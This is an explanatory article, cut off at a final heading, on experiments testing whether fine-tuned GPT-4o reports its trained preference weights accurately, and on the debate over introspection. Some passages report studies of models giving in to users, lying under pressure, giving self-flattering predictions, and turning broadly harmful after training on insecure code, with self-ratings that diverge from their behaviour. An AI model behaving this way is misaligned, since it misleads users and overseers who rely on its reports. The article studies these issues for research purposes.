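# Fine-tuned language models' reports of the preference weights trained into them (Plunkett et al., 2025)

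## How random preferences were trained into GPT-4o and how well it reported them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using billions of numerical parameters that its developers set by training it on a very large body of writing. A model asked to choose between two apartments can give reasons for its choice, but those reasons may have little to do with how it chose. Its training text is full of people explaining what they like about apartments, so it can write a sensible explanation whether or not that explanation matches the computation behind its answer. Researchers who want to know what drives a model's choices have therefore mostly studied how its answers change with the question, or examined the network's internals to work out what its parts do.

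In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) checked models' reports of their own preferences against the models' choices. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both released by OpenAI in 2024, to choose according to numerical preferences that the researchers had generated at random. The training examples showed choices but not the numbers. When asked for the numbers, the models gave moderately accurate answers, which correlated at about .5 with the preferences that their choices actually followed (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A second round of training, on examples of correct reports, raised this correlation to about .75. The study did not test the systems in use today.

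The researchers used fine-tuning to train attribute weights into the models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which adjusts its parameters so that its answers become more like those in the examples. An attribute weight is a number for how strongly, and in which direction, one feature of an option affects a choice. A condo buyer with a weight of 80 on ceiling height and 20 on floor area cares four times as much about going from the lowest ceiling on offer to the highest as about going from the smallest condo to the largest. A negative weight on ceiling height, such as −80, means the buyer prefers lower ceilings.

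The researchers compared two lists of weights using the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. It is high when attributes with large weights on one list tend to have large weights on the other. It does not depend on scale, so a model that reported exactly half of every weight it used would still get an r of 1.

### Two earlier experiments

The experiment grew out of two others. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in October 2024, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a different model can. Each question was about a property of an answer the model had not yet given, such as its second character, or whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be odd or even. The researchers fine-tuned one model to answer such questions about itself and a second model to answer them about the first. The first model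 did better on tasks that neither had seen in training. Meta's Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's.

This is knowledge of what the model will answer, but not necessarily of why. Binder and colleagues point out that a model could succeed by computing its answer internally and then reading off the second character. Their models also struggled when the answer was long, such as a story.

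In a January 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risks. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could then name the tendency even though nothing in the prompt revealed it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models can detect changes to their own internal states, gives an example from that work in which a model was asked about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and answered "Risk-seeking".

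An answer like that is right or wrong, but it doesn't show how strong the tendency is or what else affects the choice. Plunkett and colleagues also trained a model on examples of behaviour and then asked it to describe what it had learned, but they trained in 500 preference weights instead of a single tendency.

### Building the preferences

The 500 numbers belong to 100 characters with five attributes each. Every character makes only one kind of choice: Macbeth chooses between condos, Thor between refrigerators, Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, draw up the characters, the kinds of choice and the attributes, and then tidied the results a little by hand. The characters help to keep the hundred sets of preferences apart. They also avoid a clash with earlier training that teaches models to deny having preferences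 of their own. (The researchers have since run similar experiments without characters, telling the model to choose for itself, and got similar results.)

For each character they drew five numbers at random, every value between −100 and 100 being equally likely. These are the target weights, the random weights that generated the training choices, and they stayed fixed for the whole experiment. Since square feet and decibels do not add up, each attribute first goes onto a common scale. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, who later gave the same task to models with public weights, write the rule out in full. In words, a raw value becomes its distance from the lowest possible value, divided by the whole range:

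xᵢ = (raw valueᵢ − minimumᵢ) / (maximumᵢ − minimumᵢ)

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w₁ to w₅ are the character's target weights. The character chooses the option with the higher score, however small the margin. The researchers applied this rule to 50 pairs of options for each character, which gave 5,000 examples, and fine-tuned both models on them. Each example described two options and gave the character's choice, but included none of the weights.

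### One choice worked through

Plunkett and colleagues print one of their prompts in full. It has the model imagine being Jason Bourne, describes two central vacuum systems and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. The figures for the two systems in this table come from that prompt, but the ranges and Bourne's weights are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Attribute | System A | System B | Range (invented) | Normalised difference, A minus B | Weight (invented) | Difference × weight |
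|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 400 to 1,000 | −0.548 | −60 | 32.9 |
| Noise level (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 55 to 75 | 0.150 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 2 to 8 | 0.333 | 80 | 26.7 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 25 to 50 | 0.560 | −40 | −22.4 |
| Filtration efficiency (per cent) | 97 | 95 | 90 to 100 | 0.200 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Sum | | | | | | 42.2 |

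System A has 329 air watts less suction than B, which is 0.548 of the range. This Bourne has a negative weight on suction, so the shortfall adds 32.9 points in A's favour. The weight on hose reach is also negative, so A's longer hose counts against it. The five products sum to about 42. Because the sum is positive, A has the higher score, and "A" is the right answer in the training example.

Random weights produce many customers with odd preferences, such as one who wants a weak, slightly noisy vacuum cleaner with a short hose. If the weight on suction were 60 instead of −60, the sum would be about −24 and B would win.

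The model learns very little from one example. The answer "A" eliminates only the sets of weights that would have made the sum negative, which are half of all possible sets. The model needs many pairs, with the attributes traded off differently each time, to narrow down the five weights. Even then, the examples convey only the proportions among a character's weights and not their overall size, because doubling all five would never change a choice. Atkinson and colleagues removed this ambiguity from their version by rescaling every character's weights so that the largest was 100 or −100. The ambiguity matters little even without that step, because if a model got all the proportions right and set each character's largest weight to 100, its numbers would still correlate at about .99 with the original ones.

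### Measuring the weights in use

Training a model on choices does not guarantee that it learns the rule behind them. If it picked up three of Macbeth's preferences and missed two, for example, a truthful report would differ from the target weights. Plunkett and colleagues therefore measured the learned weights, the weights that a model follows after training, from its behaviour. They gave each model 50 new pairs of options per character and collected another 5,000 choices. The model made each choice in a separate context window, so it could not see its other answers. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

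They then worked backwards from the choices with logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating how several factors affect an either-or outcome:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅

Each d is a normalised difference, as in the fifth column of the table, and β₀ accounts for any general tendency to choose one of the two letters. The fitted values of β₁ to β₅ are the learned weights. If the model nearly always picks the system with the larger dirt capacity, even when the remaining attributes favour the other one, the coefficient on dirt capacity is large and positive. The researchers also started from a mild assumption that the coefficients lie near zero. Without some constraint of this kind, the estimates for a model that followed its rule perfectly would grow toward infinity.

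### Asking for the weights

The prompt for a report is almost the same as the prompt for a choice. It names the character and describes two options, but it asks how heavily the model weighted each of the five attributes in making its decision, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model must answer with only the five names and five numbers. The prompt includes the two options to put the model in the position of someone making the choice, but expressly forbids it to state the decision so that it has no choice of its own to look at.

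The researchers used ten such prompts for each character, again each in a separate context window. They discarded invalid replies, such as ones that omitted an attribute or made one up, and averaged the rest to get the reported weights. The measure of success, called faithfulness here, is the correlation between a model's learned weights and its reported weights. It compares how the model behaves with how it describes its behavior, and does not use the target weights.

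### How accurate the reports were

The training worked. The learned weights correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' reports of their weights were less exact. The brackets in the table show 95% highest-density intervals, each the narrowest range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the statistical model.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
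|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | .54 [.47, .62] | .50 [.42, .59] |
| Unmodified model's reports with the fine-tuned model's learned weights | .10 [.02, .19] | −.01 [−.09, .08] |

The trained and reported weights share about 29% of their variance for GPT-4o (the square of r = .54) and 25% for GPT-4o-mini, so most of the variation in the weights is missing from the reports. A rough calculation, which assumes that both sets of weights are normally distributed around zero, suggests that GPT-4o's reports have the right sign for about two attributes in three, compared with one in two by guessing. Anyone who relied on its report of a single preference would often be misled, but chance does not produce a correlation this large over 500 attributes.

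Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement. Fifty either-or answers are not much from which to estimate five numbers, and random error in the estimates drags a correlation toward zero. If the estimates correlated at .90 with the weights that GPT-4o really followed, a true faithfulness of .60 would show up as .54. (Atkinson and colleagues later got more out of each answer by giving the regression the probability that the model assigned to "A", so that a choice at 98% counts for more than one at 52%.)

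But GPT-4o's reports would not be near-perfect even without the noise in the estimates of its learned weights. Those estimates correlate at .84 with the target weights. If their errors are random, they must correlate at least that well with the weights the model really followed, since random error cannot create agreement with the targets. Dividing GPT-4o's measured faithfulness of .54 by .84 gives .64, the highest it could be after correcting for error in the estimates. The same calculation gives a maximum of .57 for GPT-4o-mini.

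Similar studies of people offer a loose comparison. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, then stated how much each of nine attributes had mattered to them. The correlation between the stated weights and those fitted to their choices averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a paper on how parents choose schools, puts the typical range in earlier research at .40 to .70.

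GPT-4o's .54 falls inside that range, though I would not call it human-level on that basis, and the reasons are fairly mundane.

Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results, whereas the figure for GPT-4o pools all 500 attributes. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, and a person who does that can get a correlation near 1 just by naming it. The participants could also remember the 100 choices they had just made, while the models had no earlier choices available to them.

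### Two easy explanations that the design excludes

A model could often report ordinary preferences accurately by assuming that it likes what most people like, such as quiet vacuum cleaners and high ceilings. Random target weights remove most of this advantage, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

Training in random preferences does not completely prevent a model from guessing its weights by common sense. Before any fine-tuning, a model already has native weights, which it follows in choices for which nobody has trained preferences into it, and these presumably lean toward common sense. If fine-tuning only partly overwrote them, the learned weights would still reflect some common sense, and a model could guess them with some accuracy. Plunkett and colleagues checked for this by giving the report prompts to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without the fine-tuning. The bottom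 row of the results table shows how well those reports matched the weights that the fine-tuned models had learned. The correlation is .10 for GPT-4o, or about 1% of the variance, and nil for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense may have helped GPT-4o a little, but .10 is far below the fine-tuned model's correlation of .54.

The other easy explanation is that the model infers its preferences from its own earlier answers, as an outside observer could. Someone who saw Jason Bourne reject the stronger vacuum cleaner ten times in a row could infer that he prefers weaker suction. The separate context windows rule this out, since no report prompt contained a choice by the model, and the ban on stating the decision kept the model from adding one as it answered. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical of most claims that language models can introspect, but in *Can LLMs Introspect?* they call this the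 most carefully controlled positive result in its field.

The information in the reports must therefore come from what fine-tuning changed inside the models. Training on 5,000 examples that contained only choices, and no reports, changed both how the models chose and the numbers they gave when asked how they chose. Fine-tuning could have made the reports depend on the process that makes the choices, or it could have stored a separate description of the preferences alongside that process. The dispute over whether this is introspection is about which of the two happened.

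## What training on accurate self-reports changed

After training on choices alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave reports that correlated at about .5 with the weights they followed. In their second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tried to improve the reports by fine-tuning these models, which already had the random preferences, again on examples of correct reports. They call this introspection training but say they are agnostic about whether the models introspect, so self-report training is a more neutral name.

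### Training on half of the characters

Each training example consisted of the report prompt from the first experiment and the five numbers the model should give in reply. The researchers used one example for each of the first 50 characters and then asked for reports on the other 50. The models' training had included those characters' choices, but never their weights. The researchers then repeated the process with the halves swapped and averaged the two results.

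This was very little training. It went through 50 examples three times and adjusted the models' parameters after each one, 150 times in all. Training in the preferences had taken 1,500 adjustments, each based on ten examples.

Because the weights are random, the training answers contain no information about the characters in the test. Macbeth's preference for low ceilings, for example, doesn't help predict what Thor wants from a refrigerator. If the reports on Thor improved, the models must have been making better use of information they already had.

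The correct answers in the training examples were the target weights, even though the learned weights would have been perfectly accurate. The researchers used the targets because they were worried that the learned weights were skewed toward common-sense preferences. Suppose that a character's target weight on condo size is −50, but the model has only learned −30 because it still slightly favours larger condos. Many of the model's deviations from its targets probably have this cause. If the training answers had included them, the models could have learned to shift every report toward common sense, which would have raised their scores without any better knowledge of the preferences trained into them. Target weights contain no such pattern, but using them meant training the models on slightly inaccurate descriptions of their own behaviour.

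Faithfulness rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the overall gain is .16 to .29. Reported and learned weights now shared about 55% of their variance, up from 25–29%. By the same rough calculation as before, GPT-4o now reported the right sign for about three attributes in four, up from two in three.

### New characters with no trained preferences

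Self-report training would be of limited use if it worked only for preferences deliberately trained in, so the third experiment used 100 new characters, each making a new kind of choice. Jean Valjean, for example, chose between breakfast cereals. The models had to infer what these characters would want, so the weights behind their choices were native weights.

The researchers collected 100 choices per character, twice as many as before, and used logistic regression to estimate the native weights. They asked the models for reports before and after self-report training, which this time used all 100 original characters as examples. The correlation between native and reported weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the overall gain was .21 to .35. None of the training examples involved the new characters or any native weight.

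Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' ability to explain their behaviour more generally. They add that they tested only choices between options with several attributes.

### How the trained models compare with people

Plunkett and colleagues also point out that the trained models come close to the best result they know of for people, the average of .80 from the first study of homes by Morris and colleagues (the second reached .86). The models' figures were calculated in a way closer to the coefficients for all participants together, which are lower, at .65 and .74 for homes and .52 for films. Without the participants who relied on a single attribute, these fall to .44, .58 and .43.

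The trained models look slightly worse than people or clearly better, depending on which human figure is used. None of the comparisons is quite fair, because the people had no training in reporting their weights, while the models had seen 50 correct answers first.

The human study also included a control that the study of GPT-4o lacks. Morris and colleagues recruited observers, showed each one all of an earlier participant's choices, and paid them for guessing that participant's weights accurately. The participants' own reports were still more accurate, with an average correlation .17 higher than the observers' for homes and .25 higher for films. Observers can draw on common sense and on the choices themselves, so at least part of the participants' accuracy came from something else.

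### Common sense in the third experiment

The first two experiments used random weights, so common sense could not help a model much in reporting them. The third did not use random weights, so common sense could help more. A model choosing cereal for Jean Valjean presumably draws on general ideas about cereal, and perhaps about what a poor Frenchman would want. It can draw on the same ideas when asked for its weights.

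Atkinson and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen3, a family of models with public weights. Before any training on preferences, all but the smallest model they tested gave reports more accurate than chance, and the larger models did better. They hypothesize that common sense shapes both the choices and the reports. This may also explain GPT-4o's .46 before self-report training.

The gain from .46 to .71 needs a further explanation. The training examples could not have taught the models what cereal buyers want, because the weights in them were random and often ran against common sense. If anything, they might have made the reports stranger. The training must have changed how the models turned their knowledge into numbers, but that knowledge could still have been about shoppers rather than about themselves.

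The paper lacks two controls that would help to separate these possibilities. One is to compare a model's native weights with another model's reports. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were given the same 100 new characters, and the data are public, so anyone could check whether GPT-4o-mini's reports match GPT-4o's native weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports do. The other is to ask the model how heavily a typical shopper would weigh each attribute. Such checks can change the conclusion. When Singh and colleagues re-examined two other experiments on introspection, simple classifiers given only the input predicted the supposedly internal quantities about as well as the models had.

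### Did the models learn what a minus sign means?

A less interesting explanation is that the training examples may have taught the models how to use negative numbers in their reports, though this is an inference, not a finding. The prompt asks how heavily the model weighted each attribute but does not explain what a negative number means. In ordinary English, a shopper who hates high prices weighs price heavily, so 80 is a sensible answer, but the researchers' scoring requires −80. About half the numbers in the training examples were negative, so the models could have learned this convention from them.

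Take a made-up cereal buyer whose reports get every size right but leave out the direction:

| Attribute | Weight followed | Weight reported |
|---|---|---|
| Price | −80 | 80 |
| Sugar | −60 | 60 |
| Fibre | 70 | 70 |
| Protein | 90 | 90 |
| Box size | 20 | 20 |

The correlation between the two columns is only .10. Correcting the signs for price and sugar raises it to 1, but halving every reported number leaves it at .10, because multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor does not change a correlation. If the training had only taught the models to use more of the scale, by stretching all their answers in the same proportion, the correlation would not have changed. Sign corrections can raise it a lot because they change some answers and not others.

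Training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation between GPT-4o's reported and trained weights from .54 to .74, and correcting a fairly small number of sign errors could account for that gain. If weights are spread evenly around zero, reversing a random fraction f of the signs multiplies the correlation by 1 − 2f, so getting about one sign in seven wrong would lower .74 to .54. The models must have reported direction to some extent before the training, because pure ratings of importance would have a correlation of about zero with random weights that are as often negative as positive, and GPT-4o's correlation was already .54.

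Direction has caused problems in other studies. Atkinson and colleagues used almost the same prompt and found clearly negative faithfulness in two of their smaller models, even though those models chose well. They have no firm explanation for this. Morris and colleagues had to rewrite their questions about the direction of people's preferences after participants in the first study found them confusing.

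The released data would allow a fairly direct test. One could measure how often the reported and estimated weights have the same sign, and how well their absolute values correlate, before and after self-report training. If the models mainly learned the convention for negative numbers, agreement on signs should rise while the correlation between absolute values barely changes. A new experiment could skip the training and instead add a sentence explaining negative numbers to the prompt.

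If this explanation is right, a model in the second experiment would still need information about the direction of each random preference to give it the right sign. Training would have improved only how the model reported information it already had. In the third experiment, a model could improve without any information about itself. It would only need to have learned that people dislike high prices and that this is written as −80.

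### A later study with stronger controls

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) included the kinds of control that the third experiment lacks, although they studied different behaviour. They used nine evaluations, which tested, for example, whether a model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer, lies under pressure or breaks an airline's booking rules. They compared six small and medium-sized models with three larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each of the larger models with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave twelve entries in total.

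Each evaluation covers a range of situations. In the evaluation on disputed answers, the situations are academic subjects. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject, asked the model to predict these rates, and correlated its predictions with the measurements. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, in any subject, which scores zero because the prediction does not distinguish between subjects.

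Plunkett et al. also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the correlations between the answers and the model's measured behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations.

| Information given to the model | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | .04 | .16 |
| The exact test items | .24 | .28 |

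Seeing the items helped, but asking the model about itself worked about as well as asking the general question. The two scores, .24 and .28, differ by less than the margin of error. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves did better than either, at .35. The larger models' direct self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the data don't rule out a small improvement.

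Asking about the model itself consistently made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They measured how often each model answered yes to many families of questions, then fine-tuned it to state those rates. The target was a model's tendency to agree, meaning how much more often it endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering yes than when it meant answering no. On families left out of the training, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its own tendency rose from .46 to .93. But the training also shifted the tendency, by about 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Google's Gemma. A model trained on its earlier answer rates may therefore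 partly describe how it used to behave. The gains did not carry over consistently to the other evaluations.

Self-report training could also have shifted GPT-4o's choices. Plunkett and colleagues describe the native weights in their third experiment as unchanged by fine-tuning, but do not report the size of any shift.

Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies that nobody had set at random, which a general picture of how AI assistants behave can partly predict. Such a picture cannot predict randomly set preferences, such as Macbeth's preference for low ceilings. The .04 is therefore not a failed replication of the .54 that GPT-4o achieved in the first experiment, and it does not weaken the evidence that GPT-4o could report the weights trained into it and that training improved those reports.

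Their results are much more relevant to the third experiment, where general knowledge could also explain the result. Even there, the two studies asked about different kinds of things. A weight on price influences every choice of cereal, whereas a rate of giving in to users exists only across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this kind of difference matters because a network may represent a feature of its next answer while producing that answer, and fine-tuning could connect this representation to a report, but no single answer contains a rate. This interpretation fits another of their results, in which they trained Llama to predict features of its next answer, as Binder and colleagues had done. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while its self-reports about broader tendencies hardly improved. There is also less reason to expect flattering answers about cereal than about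 lying.

Plunkett and colleagues hope that self-report training might eventually help models report dangerous influences on their choices, such as a motive to seek power. Blandfort and Pawar studied behaviour much closer to that use than choices between cereals, and found that the training brought only narrow gains.

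## Whether accurate reports are evidence of introspection

Plunkett and colleagues, following Binder and colleagues, say that a model introspects if it gives accurate information about its own internal operations and that information must have come from access to those operations. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of introspection, which is looking inward at one's own thoughts and feelings and usually suggests that they are conscious. The paper's definition makes no claim about consciousness.

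GPT-4o's accurate reports are some evidence of introspection. The model could not infer random weights from common sense, and it could not see its own choices, so the information must have come from something that training changed inside it. Self-report training strengthens this evidence because it improved the reports on characters whose weights it never revealed. A model may register its weights as it compares two options and keep them available long enough to report them.

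A model can contain correct information about a process without getting it from that process. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning may simply have made the models tend to report their weights correctly, as a side effect. The researchers' May 2025 abstract mentioned developing models' "capacity to introspect and explain their own functioning", but they removed the word "introspect" in the November 2025 version.

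### Two routes from training to an accurate report

If training on Macbeth's choices gives a model a preference for low ceilings, that preference may itself cause the model to answer −80 when someone asks about ceilings. This route to the answer best deserves to be called introspection.

Alternatively, the training may change the model in two separate ways, by creating the preference and by storing a description of it, which the model repeats when asked. The researchers call this cached self-knowledge, after the computing term for data that a program stores so that it doesn't have to work them out again. The description would be accurate after training, but if something later changed only the preference, the model would still report the old one.

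Training could teach a model a description of its preferences even if the examples contained only choices, because the parameters that produce the model's choices also produce the rest of its text. The model was also trained on many stories in which people act in ways that fit how they describe themselves. Fine-tuning that makes Macbeth more likely to pick low ceilings could therefore also make him more likely to say he likes them.

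To find out which process produces a report, one would remove the preference, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and ask again. The numbers in this table are made up.

| | Ceiling weight the model follows | Report caused by the preference | Report from a stored description |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| After removing the preference | 0 | 0 | −80 |

The two kinds of report differ only in the bottom row, so even a correlation of .99 between reported and learned weights would not show which kind a model is giving. Outside researchers cannot operate on GPT-4o in this way because OpenAI has not released its parameters. They would need a model with public parameters, like the ones Atkinson and colleagues studied.

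The test is also harder to interpret because the preference might itself be a stored fact, "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which the model uses both to choose and to report. Deleting that fact would change both the choices and the report. The report would then depend on the preference, but this dependence would not show that the model had observed itself weighing ceiling height against floor area.

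### Are the models only describing fictional characters?

Because the preferences belong to characters, it is easy to imagine that GPT-4o stored a description of them. A sceptic could say that the model had merely learned another fact about Macbeth and was not reporting on itself.

The researchers reply that the characters are not essential, because their later experiments without characters had similar results, though they have given no figures. Even in the original experiments, the weights governed choices that the model itself produced.

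This reply addresses the fiction but not the stored description, because a model could store "I prefer low ceilings" just as easily as "Macbeth prefers low ceilings".

### Causal bypassing

In November 2025, two of the study's researchers named the general problem "causal bypassing". To show that a report depends on an internal state, researchers usually change the state and check whether the report changes too. Causal bypassing happens when their intervention produces an accurate report by a route that does not pass through the state.

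Plunkett and colleagues applied this criticism to their own study, in which fine-tuning may have produced the preferences and the reports separately. It also applies to the risk-seeking models of Betley and colleagues, who had raised the possibility themselves. Experiments without fine-tuning can have the same problem. If a researcher slips a hint into a prompt, the model may use the hint and also mention it, without the use causing the mention.

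An accurate report may lack what *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls grounding. A report is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only because its developers trained it to.

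Grounding matters most in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot store a correct self-description for every situation a model might meet. Suppose a long conversation about heating bills doubles the weight a model gives to low ceilings. A grounded report could reflect the change, while a stored one would still give the old weight. Someone trying to detect a dangerous motive would want reports that stay accurate when the model does something new. Stored self-knowledge can still be useful where the model behaves as it did in training.

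### Why retraining does not solve the problem

One way to try to remove a preference is to train the model again. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did something similar with GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the models again on correct answers or secure code.

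At each stage they scored how harmful the models' answers were and had the models rate themselves. The table gives the averages for the trivia models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Latest training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | .71 | .62 |
| Correct answers | .43 | .14 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, but this doesn't show that one depended on the other. The second round of training could have changed the behaviour and the self-description separately, just as the first could have. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection.

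The table is also weak evidence that models' self-descriptions can diverge from their behaviour, since the self-ratings fell much further than the harmfulness did, mainly in the smaller models. The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the researchers counted the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt.

### Preferences that nobody trained in

The third experiment with GPT-4o seems to avoid this problem. The models had not been trained on what Jean Valjean wants from a breakfast cereal, for example, so fine-tuning on choices cannot have stored a description of those native weights. Self-report training still made the models' reports of such weights considerably more accurate.

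The result rules out the simplest version of cached self-knowledge, in which the preference training stores every number that the model later reports. But general ideas about shoppers from the model's original training could still have shaped both its choices and its reports. The researchers also did not change the native weights to see whether the reports changed with them, which is the causal test that grounding requires.

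*Introspection in LLMs* proposes testing whether a model can use information about its internal states strategically, instead of asking it for self-reports. One aim is to make it less likely that a model can succeed by relying on descriptions stored during training.

### An experiment that seemed to avoid bypassing

The researchers who named causal bypassing knew of only one experiment that seemed to rule it out, Jack Lindsey's concept-injection test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) for a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. The difference represents capitals, or shouting. Lindsey then added this difference to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

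Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported detecting one.

Naming the concept proves little, because a pattern for shouting could directly make a model talk about shouting. Saying "yes" is more interesting because the pattern has nothing to do with tampering, so it seems unlikely to produce that answer unless the model has somehow detected the change.

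One commenter suggested another explanation for a "yes" answer. An injection might incline the model to mention shouting later in its answer, and "yes, I notice something" is a natural way to introduce the subject. Lindsey then tried a prompt that told the model to name a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing, so that it could also mention shouting after saying "no". The results were similar. The commenter called this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but still wanted more experiments.

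Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections at rates above chance, often reported an injection in these trials too. The models could not reliably tell injections from manipulation through the prompt, even when given a separate answer for the latter. Their reports may therefore have meant only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test Lindsey's Claude models in the same way, because outsiders have no access to their activations.

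An ability to notice unusual states would not explain how GPT-4o produced five numbers for each character. Lindsey's design is also hard to apply to preferences. It works because the injected pattern has no obvious connection with the correct answer, "yes". Training a model to choose low ceilings, however, is closely connected with the correct answer, "−80", and that connection makes bypassing plausible.

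### Could an outsider do as well?

Some researchers think introspection requires more than grounding. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly says that they have a fever, and the fever caused the answer, but they learned about it by reading a thermometer, as anyone else could have.

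Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, a way for a system to know about itself that outside observers lack. On their definition, a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* combines this requirement with the causal one and calls for "privileged, causal self-consistency" between a model's explanations of itself and its mechanisms or behaviour.

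Song and colleagues applied their standard to a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. They had four models, including the version of GPT-4o that Plunkett and colleagues used, write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high" afterward, regardless of the actual setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models', and no better than chance.

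GPT-4o was much better than chance at reporting its preference weights, but an outsider can also estimate them from its choices. Plunkett and colleagues did this, using 50 choices per character to estimate the learned weights. Singh and colleagues point out that the model has privileged access only compared with an observer who cannot sample its choices.

The comparison also depends on how many reports the model gives and how many of its choices an outsider sees. The researchers averaged ten reports for each character. A rough calculation, which assumes that the choices follow fixed weights without error, suggests that an outsider who saw ten choices instead could estimate the weights with a correlation of about .75 with the true values. That is well above GPT-4o's .54 and about equal to its .74 after self-report training. With a single choice, the outsider's correlation would be only about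 .35, and a single report from GPT-4o might well be more accurate. GPT-4o's real choices are less consistent than this calculation assumes, which would lower the outsider's figures somewhat.

A more lenient test compares one model with another, as Binder and colleagues did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model trained to explain its own computations explains them better than a different model trained to do the same, and treats this as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues think this advantage follows from how networks are built, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while a different model must first learn to interpret them.

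The released data would allow this kind of test for the trained weights as well as the native ones. If GPT-4o-mini's reports matched GPT-4o's learned weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, the reports would seem to reflect the training examples the two models shared more than anything particular to either model.

### Does the model represent its own preferences?

Singh and colleagues do not consider privileged access enough for introspection in the strong sense. They require what they call second-order computation, in which a model has a representation of its own internal state as well as the state itself. A model that judges whether a film review is positive relies on its internal representations, but nobody would call that introspection. Likewise, a preference for low ceilings could make a model more likely to write "−80" without the model representing that it has this preference.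 Singh and colleagues praise the controls in the GPT-4o study but consider it an open question whether this condition is met.

Not everyone would apply such a strict standard for introspection. Plunkett et al. acknowledge that some philosophers think people learn about their own minds largely by thinking about the world. To find out whether you believe something, you consider whether it is true. A model that worked out how much ceiling height matters in Macbeth's choice of condo, and then reported the answer, would be doing something similar.

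The reports also describe stable traits. Macbeth's weights are the same in every choice, so a model can state them correctly without detecting anything about the decision it is making. To show that a model monitors individual decisions, researchers would need weights that change between choices for reasons the model could not infer from the prompt.

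## What happens inside models that report accurately

In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues published a study of the same task in models with public parameters, mainly the Qwen3 family, whose internals researchers can examine, unlike GPT-4o's. Dillon Plunkett worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. The training examples again contained only choices.

The researchers wanted to know what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate, and whether they could use that change to identify models that report accurately without reading the reports.

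### Small additions to a frozen model

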